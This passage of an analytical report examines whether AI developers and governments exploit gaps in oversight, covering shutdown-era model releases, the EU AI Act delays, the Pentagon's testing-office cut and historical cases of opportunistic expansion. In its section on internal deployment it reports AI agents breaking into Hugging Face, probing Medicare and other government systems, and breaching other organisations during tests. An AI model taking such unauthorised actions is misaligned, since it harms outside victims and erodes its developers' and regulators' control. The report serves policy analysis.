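The White House also has an interest in rapid expansion. According to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October to keep America ahead in AI, and its members include the chairman of the FTC. A government with this interest can loosen oversight without any developer asking it to. It can also tighten oversight when a model frightens it, as it did in 2026.

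Congress has had trouble finding out which is happening. The House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) quotes an October letter in which Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint is about the whole department, not the AI centre in particular, but if the centre publishes nothing and the department ignores letters, legislators have few ways to learn what the tests found.

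### One record release in a 43-day shutdown

The shutdown has clear start and end dates, which allows a simple test. If developers rush to release models while overseers are away, those 43 days should have more releases than usual.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into a single score. Epoch AI reports that seven models set a new record on it in 2025, each on a different day.

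| Model | Release date | Score | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March | 144.63 | 1.96 |
| o3 | 16 April | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | 10 June | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December | 155.07 | 2.01 |

At a rate of seven records in 365 days, one would expect about 0.8 records (7 × 43/365) during the 43-day shutdown. GPT-5 Pro set the only one, on the seventh day. According to The Decoder, the median leading model since February 2024 has held the lead for about seven weeks, so one change of leader in six weeks is ordinary.

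The single record from the 43-day shutdown is little evidence of whether the shutdown mattered. If records arrive at random, the probability of exactly one in that period is 36% at the usual rate and 32% at double that rate. Chance would have been an unlikely explanation only if there had been four or more records, which would happen just 9% of the time even at double the usual rate. The test was therefore unlikely to detect even a large effect.

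The one record set during the shutdown is also doubtful, because GPT-5 Pro may not have been better than GPT-5. It scored 0.29 points higher, and Epoch's 90% confidence interval for its score runs from 148.88 to 152.47. Counting only gains of more than half a point leaves five records in the year and none in the shutdown. If all gains count, extending the period by a week, on the theory that agencies needed time to catch up, adds Gemini 3 Pro, for a total of two. A researcher who chose the rules after seeing the dates could therefore report zero, one or two records.

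Another Epoch AI table lists GPT-5 Pro's release as 7 October, but the model's technical name includes the date 6 October. Both dates fall in the shutdown, so the difference doesn't affect the count. The October release let outside programmers start building products on the model, but OpenAI had offered it to its highest-paying ChatGPT subscribers since August. Either way, OpenAI must have trained the model well before the shutdown sent any FTC staff home.

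There was also little the shutdown could change, because developers did not need approval from the FTC or CAISI to release a new model. Even when the agencies' staff were at work, a developer's chance of being stopped before release was close to zero.

The months after CAISI went silent provide no clearer evidence of opportunism. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the day the Journal published its article, but the timing means very little because a company can't prepare a frontier model in a day. Fable 5 set a record in Epoch's main table and fell just short of one in Epoch's other table. The main table lists no further record up to at least 2 August. At the rate of the year so far, about 1.4 records would have been normal in those 54 days, and there would be none by chance about a quarter of the time.

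### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

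The change gave Anthropic more freedom to expand at a time when federal oversight was weak, but it did not coincide with any particular loss of monitoring. The shutdown had been over for more than three months, and CAISI was still publishing. The government was also paying attention to Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Defense Secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models.

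Anthropic announced the change openly to the people most likely to object, so concealment is a poor explanation, though a company that expects no penalty has little need to hide. Competition explains the change better. A developer that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay, and the world may be no safer if its rivals continue. The pledge's new condition fits this reasoning because it depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and it has no obvious connection with the number of staff at CAISI.

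More monitoring might not have changed the decision, because even a fully staffed CAISI that published every week would have had no power to make the other developers pause. A law binding all the developers might have made a difference, but the United States had never had one, so its absence was not a reduction in oversight.

### Gaps on a published timetable

The European Union has delayed the AI Act's duties for developers of "high-risk" systems, leaving a gap in oversight that is known in advance. These systems include software that sorts job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human supervision. The duties for most such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force from 27 July, moved them to 2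 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The delay took effect six days before the main duties would have started. It is an unusual gap under the definition used here, because the EU postponed oversight that had not yet begun. Regulators will see less in 2027 than they would have under the old timetable, but no less than they saw in 2025.

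The transition rules give companies a reason to launch early. Under Article 111 of the Act, the high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities that use such systems have a separate deadline in 2030. Suppose a company has new hiring software that would cost €2 million to bring into line with the Act. By launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the company can avoid that cost for as long as it does not significantly change the design. Rushing the launch is worthwhile for the company if the resulting mistakes cost it less than €2 million.

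The dates are public and companies can adjust to them, as with the American air-pollution monitors. The statistical evidence for opportunism was strongest under those conditions. But the exemption loses value if the company needs to improve its product. AI software changes quickly, so hiring software left unchanged since 2027 may have few buyers in 2029.

A surge of launches just before December 2027, followed by a lull, would be good evidence that developers had hurried to launch before the EU's duties for high-risk systems applied. These launches might be difficult to count, because one of the duties they avoid is registration in the EU's public database, which is the most obvious source of data.

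A similar deadline has already passed for general-purpose AI models, the broad category that includes frontier models. The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Epoch's main table shows no rush to release models before the 2025 deadline. It lists two models released in the two weeks before the deadline, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, and six in the two weeks from it, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out five days too late to qualify for the extra time. However, the six came from only two companies, and developers had little to gain from releasing early because the European Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

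### Restrictions, investigations and pauses

Some oversight increased in 2026, occasionally with little warning. In April Anthropic said that its Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that it was too dangerous to release to the public. Gold reports that the Commerce Department later used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, over concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. The White House also asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to government-approved partners. Gold does not date the withdrawal, but Epoch's release date for Fable 5 suggests that it happened after CAISI had gone quiet.

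Anthropic called the government's actions overblown, and OpenAI said the approach was unsustainable. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, and both companies released their models widely. The restrictions still show that a developer could not treat CAISI's silence as permission, and that the government relied heavily on developers for information. Anthropic itself had said publicly that Mythos was dangerous, and another company might conclude that it would be wiser to say less.

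The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, the day the high-risk duties would have begun. It can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal from the market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's retreat in 2026 was therefore only partial. In the same week, it postponed oversight of hiring software and strengthened its oversight of frontier developers, which is the change that matters most to OpenAI and Anthropic.

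The FTC has also become more active since it furloughed its staff. On 30 September 2026, an official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Such an investigation can examine what companies did months earlier, including during the furlough. If developers expect that, a short furlough protects them less than it seems to.

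Developers also slowed themselves down. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. A group of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which six months earlier had dropped its pledge to pause, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Epoch finds that the best score on its index rises by about 14 points a year, so a two-week halt sets a leading developer back by roughly half a point, more than GPT-5 Pro gained over GPT-5.

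A company intent on exploiting weak oversight would not have volunteered for any of this. But the pauses followed incidents that were already public or soon would be, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have paused for as long if nobody outside had noticed. If publicity helps make developers stop, ending the publication of government test results removes a restraint even if the tests continue.

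### What happens inside the companies

Release dates and published policies cover only what developers choose to disclose. Internal deployment is the least visible to outsiders. A developer could have doubled the number of agents it used internally during the shutdown, and the public record would still have shown one release.

An OpenAI agent acted without authorisation in the systems of Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people, and the company did not disclose the incident promptly. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), OpenAI's agents probed government sites in the summer of 2026, but the public heard about it only in late September. This was not opportunistic expansion, because nobody at OpenAI had planned to expand into Medicare's systems. But the company could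 have delayed disclosure just as easily if the expansion had been planned, which suggests that outsiders may have to wait as long to learn of a deliberate one.

Part of such a delay may be innocent, because a developer may not yet know what its models have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that they were probably responsible until 20 July. It disclosed this within days. Anthropic took longer to disclose a similar problem. On 30 July it said that its models had breached three organisations during tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). An outsider can't tell from those dates how much of the delay Anthropic spent discovering the breaches and how much it spent deciding to disclose them.

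These incidents had victims outside the company, who might notice something and complain, but an internal deployment that goes as planned has no victims. If a developer uses a new model for its own research, its employees may be the only witnesses. Satellite photographs of the data centre do not show which model is running inside.

The June executive order does little about developers' internal use of models before release. A developer may ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, but it doesn't have to. The government's 30 days of access come just before the developer shares the model with others, so the developer could already have used it internally for a year.

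A voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026 might extend oversight further inside the companies. At a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are also to announce by then how they will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Independent committees of their boards are to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose their own auditors, and the milestones the White House announced do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

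## Military AI and the cut in independent weapons testing

The American armed forces have less say over who checks their most expensive weapons than AI companies have over who audits them. In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is part of the Pentagon but reports to both Congress and the Defense Secretary. Pete Hegseth, the current secretary, halved its staff in May 2025, and in January 2026 he ordered the whole department to adopt AI faster.

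### Between development and the battlefield

The armed service that buys a weapon also tests it. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in conditions like those of combat. Live-fire tests show what happens when the weapon hits a target or is hit itself. DOT&E reviews the service's test plan, often through many drafts, then checks that the service ran the test as designed and that the data support the conclusions. It then writes its own assessment, which may contradict the service's.

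By law, the office must approve the test plan and report the results for any programme that costs more than $525 million to develop (in 2020 dollars) or $3 billion to buy, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025).

By the time a military service tests a weapon, it has usually spent years on the project and staked much of its reputation on it. The service's testers also answer to the same leaders as the officers who bought the weapon. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, called DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, that the Air Force's own test centre may lack the influence to get a fault fixed, whereas the press and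 Congress read DOT&E's annual report. The office makes Congress more likely to notice a bad weapon, and much of the response then comes from Congress.

### The May 2025 order

Before the order, the office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians and 12 military, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth's memo of 27 May cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended all contractor support within seven days. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the contractors at another 100 to 200 people. The military share of the staff rose from about one in eight to one in three, which may also have weakened the office's independence, because officers normally return to the services whose weapons they judged.

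Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* noted that he did not specify which functions would go or how that would save money. The Pentagon's general downsizing doesn't explain so deep a cut, because its civilian workforce as a whole lost only about 10% of its posts in 2025 (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*).

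Unnamed sources quoted by Military Times also attributed the cut to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which has an official price of $175 billion. Raymond O'Toole, the office's acting director, had told senior leaders that he would add the project to the list of programmes the office oversees. Officials feared that testers would slow it down and complained to the White House. One source said the office had been warned that the project "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". In his memo, Hegseth replaced O'Toole and cut the staff.

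Outsiders can't check these accounts or know what the sources stood to gain. If the accounts are right, the office lost much of its staff partly because it tried to do its job on one programme, a missile shield rather than an AI system.

### What the auditors found

From January to June 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the cut. For *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order, read internal documents and interviewed officials. They also reviewed records from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that stores the Pentagon's test data. GAO's table of authorised civilian posts shows that the testing office has recovered unevenly.

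| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The table seems to leave out 37 posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's total before the cut as 126 posts, 20 of them vacant. The missing posts may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished. One covered space and missile defence, and the other covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The second sounds like the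 most likely place for AI expertise, though the cyber unit, which has regained most of its posts, may have some too.

The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, and the department had cancelled or merged others. DOT&E decided that some no longer needed oversight. Only this last group could include weapons that will get less scrutiny before they reach troops, and those removals may have been sensible.

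The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. Even starting from the lower figure of 89 posts, the office went from about 3 programmes per post to nearly 6 in June 2025, and it still had almost 4 in January 2026 if the list stayed at 173. This measure is crude, because some posts are administrative and a new bomber takes more work than a new radio. But it fits what the office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO. They had more programmes to watch, often in fields they didn't know, and the office was short of expertise in electronic warfare. When the contractors left, they lost access to test data for about two months. They also had fewer secure rooms for work on classified weapons.

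GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. That conclusion rests heavily on interviews with action officers, who had lost colleagues to the cut and had an interest in showing that it mattered. The staffing figures do not depend on their opinions. GAO also said the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but its summary does not include which ones or how much time they saved.

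The auditors made no formal recommendations, but suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of classified and fast-track programmes, whether the director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data and more secure workspace. Fast-track programmes use the "middle tier of acquisition", which skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw just 15 of about 110. The cut may not be the reason for the low number, because Congress had already given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

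The public also lost access to the office's unclassified annual reports. The office had removed all of them from its website by 31 July 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official justified the removal by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That fear is reasonable for a large collection of reports about faulty weapons, but adversaries have had years to copy the old reports, so removing them now mainly limits access for everyone else.

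### Deployment speeds up

Hegseth's AI strategy, issued on 9 January 2026, requires the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to field the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release and to make this speed a main criterion when buying models (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its users intend.

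Hegseth also called for an end to "blockers to" data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The literal meaning is that he wanted to remove whatever holds up testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing among the obstacles. His speech three days later, reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, has the same ambiguity. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight told military contractors to expect less time for testing.

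The board cannot waive DOT&E's legal duty to oversee the largest programmes. But a commercial AI model may never qualify as one. The company and its investors have already paid to develop it, so defence officials could buy it for far less than the $3 billion that triggers the law.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI companies' products on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX and Oracle, which joined a few hours after the others. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) explains that Anthropic was absent because of its dispute with the department over safety restrictions on military use. A supplier that can forbid some uses of its model has some oversight of the military, but Hegseth's strategy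 removes that check by requiring contracts to permit "any lawful use".

Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) orders military and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also requires companies to get the government's approval before disabling or changing a system that the forces depend on. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as putting the speed of adoption before careful governance, whereas Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the administration as more cautious than when it took office in 2025.

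The text supports both readings, because Trump also ordered rigorous testing and a new test range for AI. He gave the Defense Secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. He did not mention DOT&E. These officials lead organisations that will use the AI systems, so the systems may be tested extensively without an independent tester.

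Military planners are also considering a larger role for AI in choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April but did not publish. The planners foresee systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, whereas now a human starts it. The Pentagon replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

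AI's role in the war with Iran is harder to establish. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had expanded its use of AI as part of the war, but her assertion does not establish which systems the forces used or how well anyone had tested them. Bloomberg also mentions an American investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, but does not connect the strike with AI.

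### A monitor removed in the open

Hegseth wanted faster deployment, had authority over DOT&E, the office that could slow it, and announced the cut in a public memo and a video. Nobody distracted the office's staff or waited for them to be distracted. Like the transport minister who abolishes the office that certifies driverless lorries, and unlike the coastguard's neighbour, Hegseth could make the overseer less likely to stop him.

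Congress learned of the cut at once, ordered the GAO audit and passed a law requiring the department to request enough money for the office. It also wanted a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of its 2026 spending law, but the office had not delivered one by May. Congress knew that it would get less information about weapons, but it could not tell from this which weapons had faults.

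The cut and the AI strategy may share a cause, rather than one having led to the other. An official who values speed above scrutiny would both shrink the testing office, DOT&E, and deploy AI quickly, and might have issued the same strategy even if the office had kept all 94 testers. The department was already moving in this direction. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* calls the January document the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years and finds much in common with the Biden administration's 2023 version. If a preference for speed caused both, rebuilding DOT&E would help find faults but might do little to slow deployment.

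Opportunism is more likely lower down, among the officers who run individual programmes. They did not order the cut, but they know that the office has fewer people to examine their work. Action officers told GAO it was possible that the services would use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. A manager who chose that route because DOT&E was short of staff would be exploiting the cut that Hegseth ordered.

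### Is the delay worth it?

The best argument for the cut starts from the overlap between DOT&E and the services, which run the tests and write the first evaluations. A former senior official told Defense One that a smaller DOT&E was therefore unlikely to make equipment less safe. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, valued the office's work but called it "burdensome" and thought some reduction might make sense. Independent oversight also sometimes fails: the KC-46 tanker needed a costly redesign of the cameras its crew use for refuelling, even though DOT&E existed long before the aircraft did.

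People can also die if delay leaves troops without something that works. Hegseth has said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument for speed is stronger for AI than for tanks, because three newer models might surpass one that spends six months in testing. Hegseth's strategy relies instead on giving AI to users, collecting their complaints within days and sending out corrections. That is a sensible way to improve a program that drafts memos, but it is less suitable for one that recommends targets, because a fault may appear only in combat and nobody can reverse a strike.

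Suppose an AI tool does 1 unit of good a month, a serious flaw in it would do 30 units of harm, and a three-month test would certainly find the flaw. Delaying the tool for the test loses 3 units of good, so the test is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 3/30, or 10%. A manager under pressure to deliver may put the chance at 2%, while a tester may put it at 20%. With a smaller testing office, the decision more often depends on the manager's estimate.

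Critics' strongest argument is that the people who built or bought a weapon are the least likely to look hard for its faults, and that the services' tests are only as good as their plans. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, summed up the attraction of the cut as "No testers, no failures." LaPlante added that the Pentagon could not easily replace the lost experts and would need them more as weapons came to depend on AI. Frequent updates add to the problem, because a test of one version may reveal little about the version that replaces it a month later. The cut is projected to save only about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the department requested for 2027.

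Some arguments for reform also support having more testers. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising weapons tests, and the Pentagon accepted seven fully and five in part. The auditors wanted testers to join programmes earlier and test in shorter cycles. Both would make testing faster, but an office that has lost staff would struggle to do either. The former official cited by Defense One said that a change in testing standards would be more worrying than a loss of staff. Less than eight months later, Hegseth gave the Barrier Removal Board power to waive requirements, which could include some of those standards.

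### Evidence of less-tested AI

To show that the cut put less-tested AI into service, an investigator would need to identify specific systems. The clearest example would be a system that DOT&E was overseeing, or would have overseen under its 2024 practice, whose tests the department dropped or shortened after May 2025 and whose delivery date became earlier. The evidence would be stronger if AI programmes that left the oversight list reached troops sooner than similar ones that stayed on it, provided they had not left because their testing was complete. The Barrier Removal Board's waivers would show whether it had set aside any tests, and fault reports from users would show whether those tests would have mattered.

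GAO found a higher risk of undocumented faults in weapons generally, but it did not confirm that a faulty weapon had reached troops, and its summary does not discuss AI. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross named no badly tested AI system in their August letter, though they would have had good reason to if they knew of one. They asked Hegseth how the department would test the programmes that had left the list.

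A chatbot on a classified network may not help answer the question. If DOT&E never oversaw such products, the cut did not reduce their testing, however little they received. An investigator would first have to learn which AI systems the office was examining in early 2025. Its annual reports would be the obvious place to start, but the public can no longer read them on its website.

Congress may soon press harder for the records. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and in its *Defense Readout* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects Jack Reed, who called the cut "reckless and damaging", to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January. The department therefore has a reason to hurry. On 2 December, defence officials set near-term deadlines for a new autonomous warfare command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*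 (2026). But Hegseth had proposed the command in early October, a month before the election, so the officials may simply have been carrying out his plan.

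## Historical cases of opportunistic expansion and how far they carry over to AI

Outsiders may wait decades for the Pentagon's records of why officials hurried in 2026. Historians can already read the records of some older expansions, and a few include what leaders said about a distracted rival before they acted. People often cite the five cases below to argue that states expand while others are busy. For each, it helps to ask what the state had already planned, what its leaders said about the distraction, and what else could explain the timing.

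The table grades evidence as strong if, before the move, leaders gave the rival's difficulties as a reason to act then. Evidence is mixed if the circumstances fit but no record of them saying so has been found, and weak if the dates or the records point to another reason.

| Case | Date of the move | Who was occupied, and with what | Evidence of opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia rejects the Black Sea clauses | 31 October 1870 | France, losing a war with Prussia | Strong |
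| Germany remilitarises the Rhineland | 7 March 1936 | Britain, in a dispute with Italy over Abyssinia | Strong |
| The Soviet Union crushes the Hungarian rising | 4 November 1956 | Britain and France, at war with Egypt | Weak |
| China attacks India | 20 October 1962 | The United States, over Soviet missiles in Cuba | Weak |
| China takes the western Paracels | 19–20 January 1974 | The United States, leaving Vietnam, and South Vietnam, fighting the North | Mixed |

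### Russia and the Black Sea, 1870

After Russia lost the Crimean War, the Treaty of Paris of March 1856 barred it from keeping a war fleet or building naval forts on the Black Sea. In April, Britain, France and Austria promised one another that they would hold Russia to the treaty. Alexander Gorchakov became Russia's foreign minister that year and spent the next fourteen years looking for a chance to escape the Black Sea clauses.

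The opportunity came when France declared war on Prussia on 19 July 1870. On 2 September the Prussians captured Napoleon III and his army at Sedan. *Politics of Russia in Europe 1870-1875* (Kovačević, 2018) describes the meeting of the Tsar's ministers on 27 October, the day another French army surrendered at Metz. The argument for acting was that France "was down", that Austria-Hungary could not risk opposing Russia without France, and that Britain was isolated. Gorchakov also wanted to move while Prussia still needed Russian support, because he didn't trust Bismarck to be as helpful after the war. On 31 October he told the other signatories that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the clauses.

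Gorchakov gave a different reason in public. His circular, translated in The Times' *The Treaty of 1856*, begins with the "successive alterations" that other powers had made to the treaties of Europe. A reader in London who knew only the circular's text and timing could have suspected opportunism but not shown it.

Gorchakov had proposed the same step four years earlier. Clark (2023), in *Prens Gorçakov ve Karadeniz Sorunu, 1866*, the Turkish translation of a 1942 article, quotes his memorandum of the result. The Tsar's brother and the ministers of war and finance unanimously rejected the plan as dangerous in the circumstances, and the finance minister feared for Russia's credit. The Tsar sympathised with Gorchakov but gave way. (Clark dates the meeting to September 1866, Kovačević to November.)

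The two meetings compare unusually well because the minister, the Tsar and the treaty were the same at both. The biggest change was that France could no longer fight in 1870. Prussian support does not explain why Russia acted that year, since Bismarck had hinted at it in 1866 and firmly promised it in 1868, and Russia still waited two years. The Russian army may have been readier by then, but the finance minister again urged caution.

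France was still paying attention but no longer had the capacity to respond. Britain was in nearly the same position, as it protested but had no ally on the continent. A conference in London approved the change in March 1871. Russia had gained the right to keep a fleet in the Black Sea, but it still had almost none there when it went to war with Turkey in 1877.

### The Rhineland, 1936

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to keep troops in the Rhineland, its border region with France and Belgium. Britain and Italy guaranteed the arrangement at Locarno in 1925. Hitler had long intended to end it, which leaves the question of why he did so in March 1936.

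The best evidence is a record of a conversation with Hitler on 14 February, written by Ulrich von Hassell, the German ambassador in Rome. *7. März 1936* (Funke, 1970) reports that Hitler said he had always had the spring of 1937 in mind, but that the right psychological moment might have come already. He reasoned that if he waited, his army would be stronger and Russia and Japan might be fighting each other, but other countries were rearming too. He thought Britain was in poor military shape and occupied with other problems, and that France had troubles at home. He expected economic sanctions at worst.

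Britain's main problem was Italy's invasion of Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935. Britain had sent warships to the Mediterranean to deter Mussolini, and even those precautions stripped other bases of forces. If Hassell's record is right, Hitler brought his expansion forward by about a year, partly because Britain, an overseer, was busy.

Konstantin von Neurath, Hitler's foreign minister, thought the decisive reason was domestic, since enthusiasm for the regime was fading and Hitler wanted a national triumph to revive it. Both explanations can be true, because an unenthusiastic public raised what Hitler stood to gain and Britain's difficulties lowered the risk. Hitler used a new treaty between France and the Soviet Union as his excuse. He told Hassell it was the occasion for the move, and Funke finds that he never called it the reason.

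The success of this move did not depend on anyone being inattentive. In January, the French ambassador in Berlin had warned German officials that they seemed to be looking for a pretext to occupy the zone. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of being noticed was close to 1, and Hitler was betting that the chance of a response was low.

Hitler was less confident about reoccupying the Rhineland than he later claimed. Watt, in *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*, reports that the German troops were to withdraw if France acted, and that Hitler lost his nerve on 5 March and discussed calling the operation off. French intelligence helped him by overestimating his forces. It counted members of Nazi organisations as soldiers and put the total in the Rhineland at 265,000 men, when there were about 35,000, including armed police.

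Britain might have stayed out even without the Abyssinian crisis. Newspapers across the political spectrum opposed action, and Lord Lothian, a British politician, remarked that the Germans were only going into "their own back garden". So the crisis probably affected the timing of Hitler's move, but may have made little difference to whether it succeeded.

### Hungary during Suez, 1956

Soviet forces attacked Budapest on 4 November 1956, while Britain and France were trying to retake the Suez Canal from Egypt. Notes that Vladimir Malin, a Communist Party official, took at meetings of the Soviet leadership suggest that Moscow did not use Suez as cover. The Wilson Center calls them the only known record of the key sessions made at the time.

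On 23 October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev favoured sending troops to Budapest, according to the National Security Archive's *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (1956). Israel began the Suez war six days later by invading Sinai, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Israeli Invasion of Sinai and the Anglo-French Ultimatum, October 29–30*. The first Soviet intervention therefore cannot have been a response to the war.

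The second Soviet intervention in Hungary might have been opportunistic. By 28 October Khrushchev wanted a ceasefire and a withdrawal. The summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (1956) attributes this to a wish to avoid complications like those Britain and France faced in Egypt. On 31 October, with the Suez war under way, he reversed himself and argued for restoring order by force.

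Khrushchev argued that the "imperialists" would see a withdrawal as weakness and go on the offensive. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive translation, he said, "To Egypt they will then add Hungary." He thought his rivals were advancing, and he did not argue that the West was too busy to object. If Suez affected his decision, it probably did so by making retreat look more dangerous.

Events in Hungary explain the rest of the Soviet decision to intervene. When Anastas Mikoyan argued for negotiation on 1 November, his colleagues answered that they had to keep Hungary in the Soviet sphere and stop the revolt from spreading, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of the session. They were trying to keep a country they already dominated, so the case is a doubtful example of expansion. The United States had also made it fairly clear before the Suez war that it would not fight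 for Hungary, so the distraction of Suez could have reduced the risk of American intervention only slightly.

Suez did make it harder for the West to condemn Moscow. On 30 October, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told President Eisenhower that it was a "great tragedy" for Britain and France to act this way just as the Soviet system was collapsing. Soviet leaders may have noticed their luck without Malin recording it, since he took terse notes rather than a transcript.

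Britain, France and Israel did not time their attack on Egypt to exploit the Hungarian rising, though a suspicious observer in Moscow could have accused them of it. Their officials spent 22 to 24 October finishing the secret plan, and the Budapest rising began on 23 October, but they had been preparing for months.

### China and India, 1962

Chinese troops attacked Indian positions along the Himalayan frontier early on 20 October 1962, more than two days before President Kennedy told the public on the evening of 22 October that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. American officials had identified the missiles by 16 October but kept the discovery secret.

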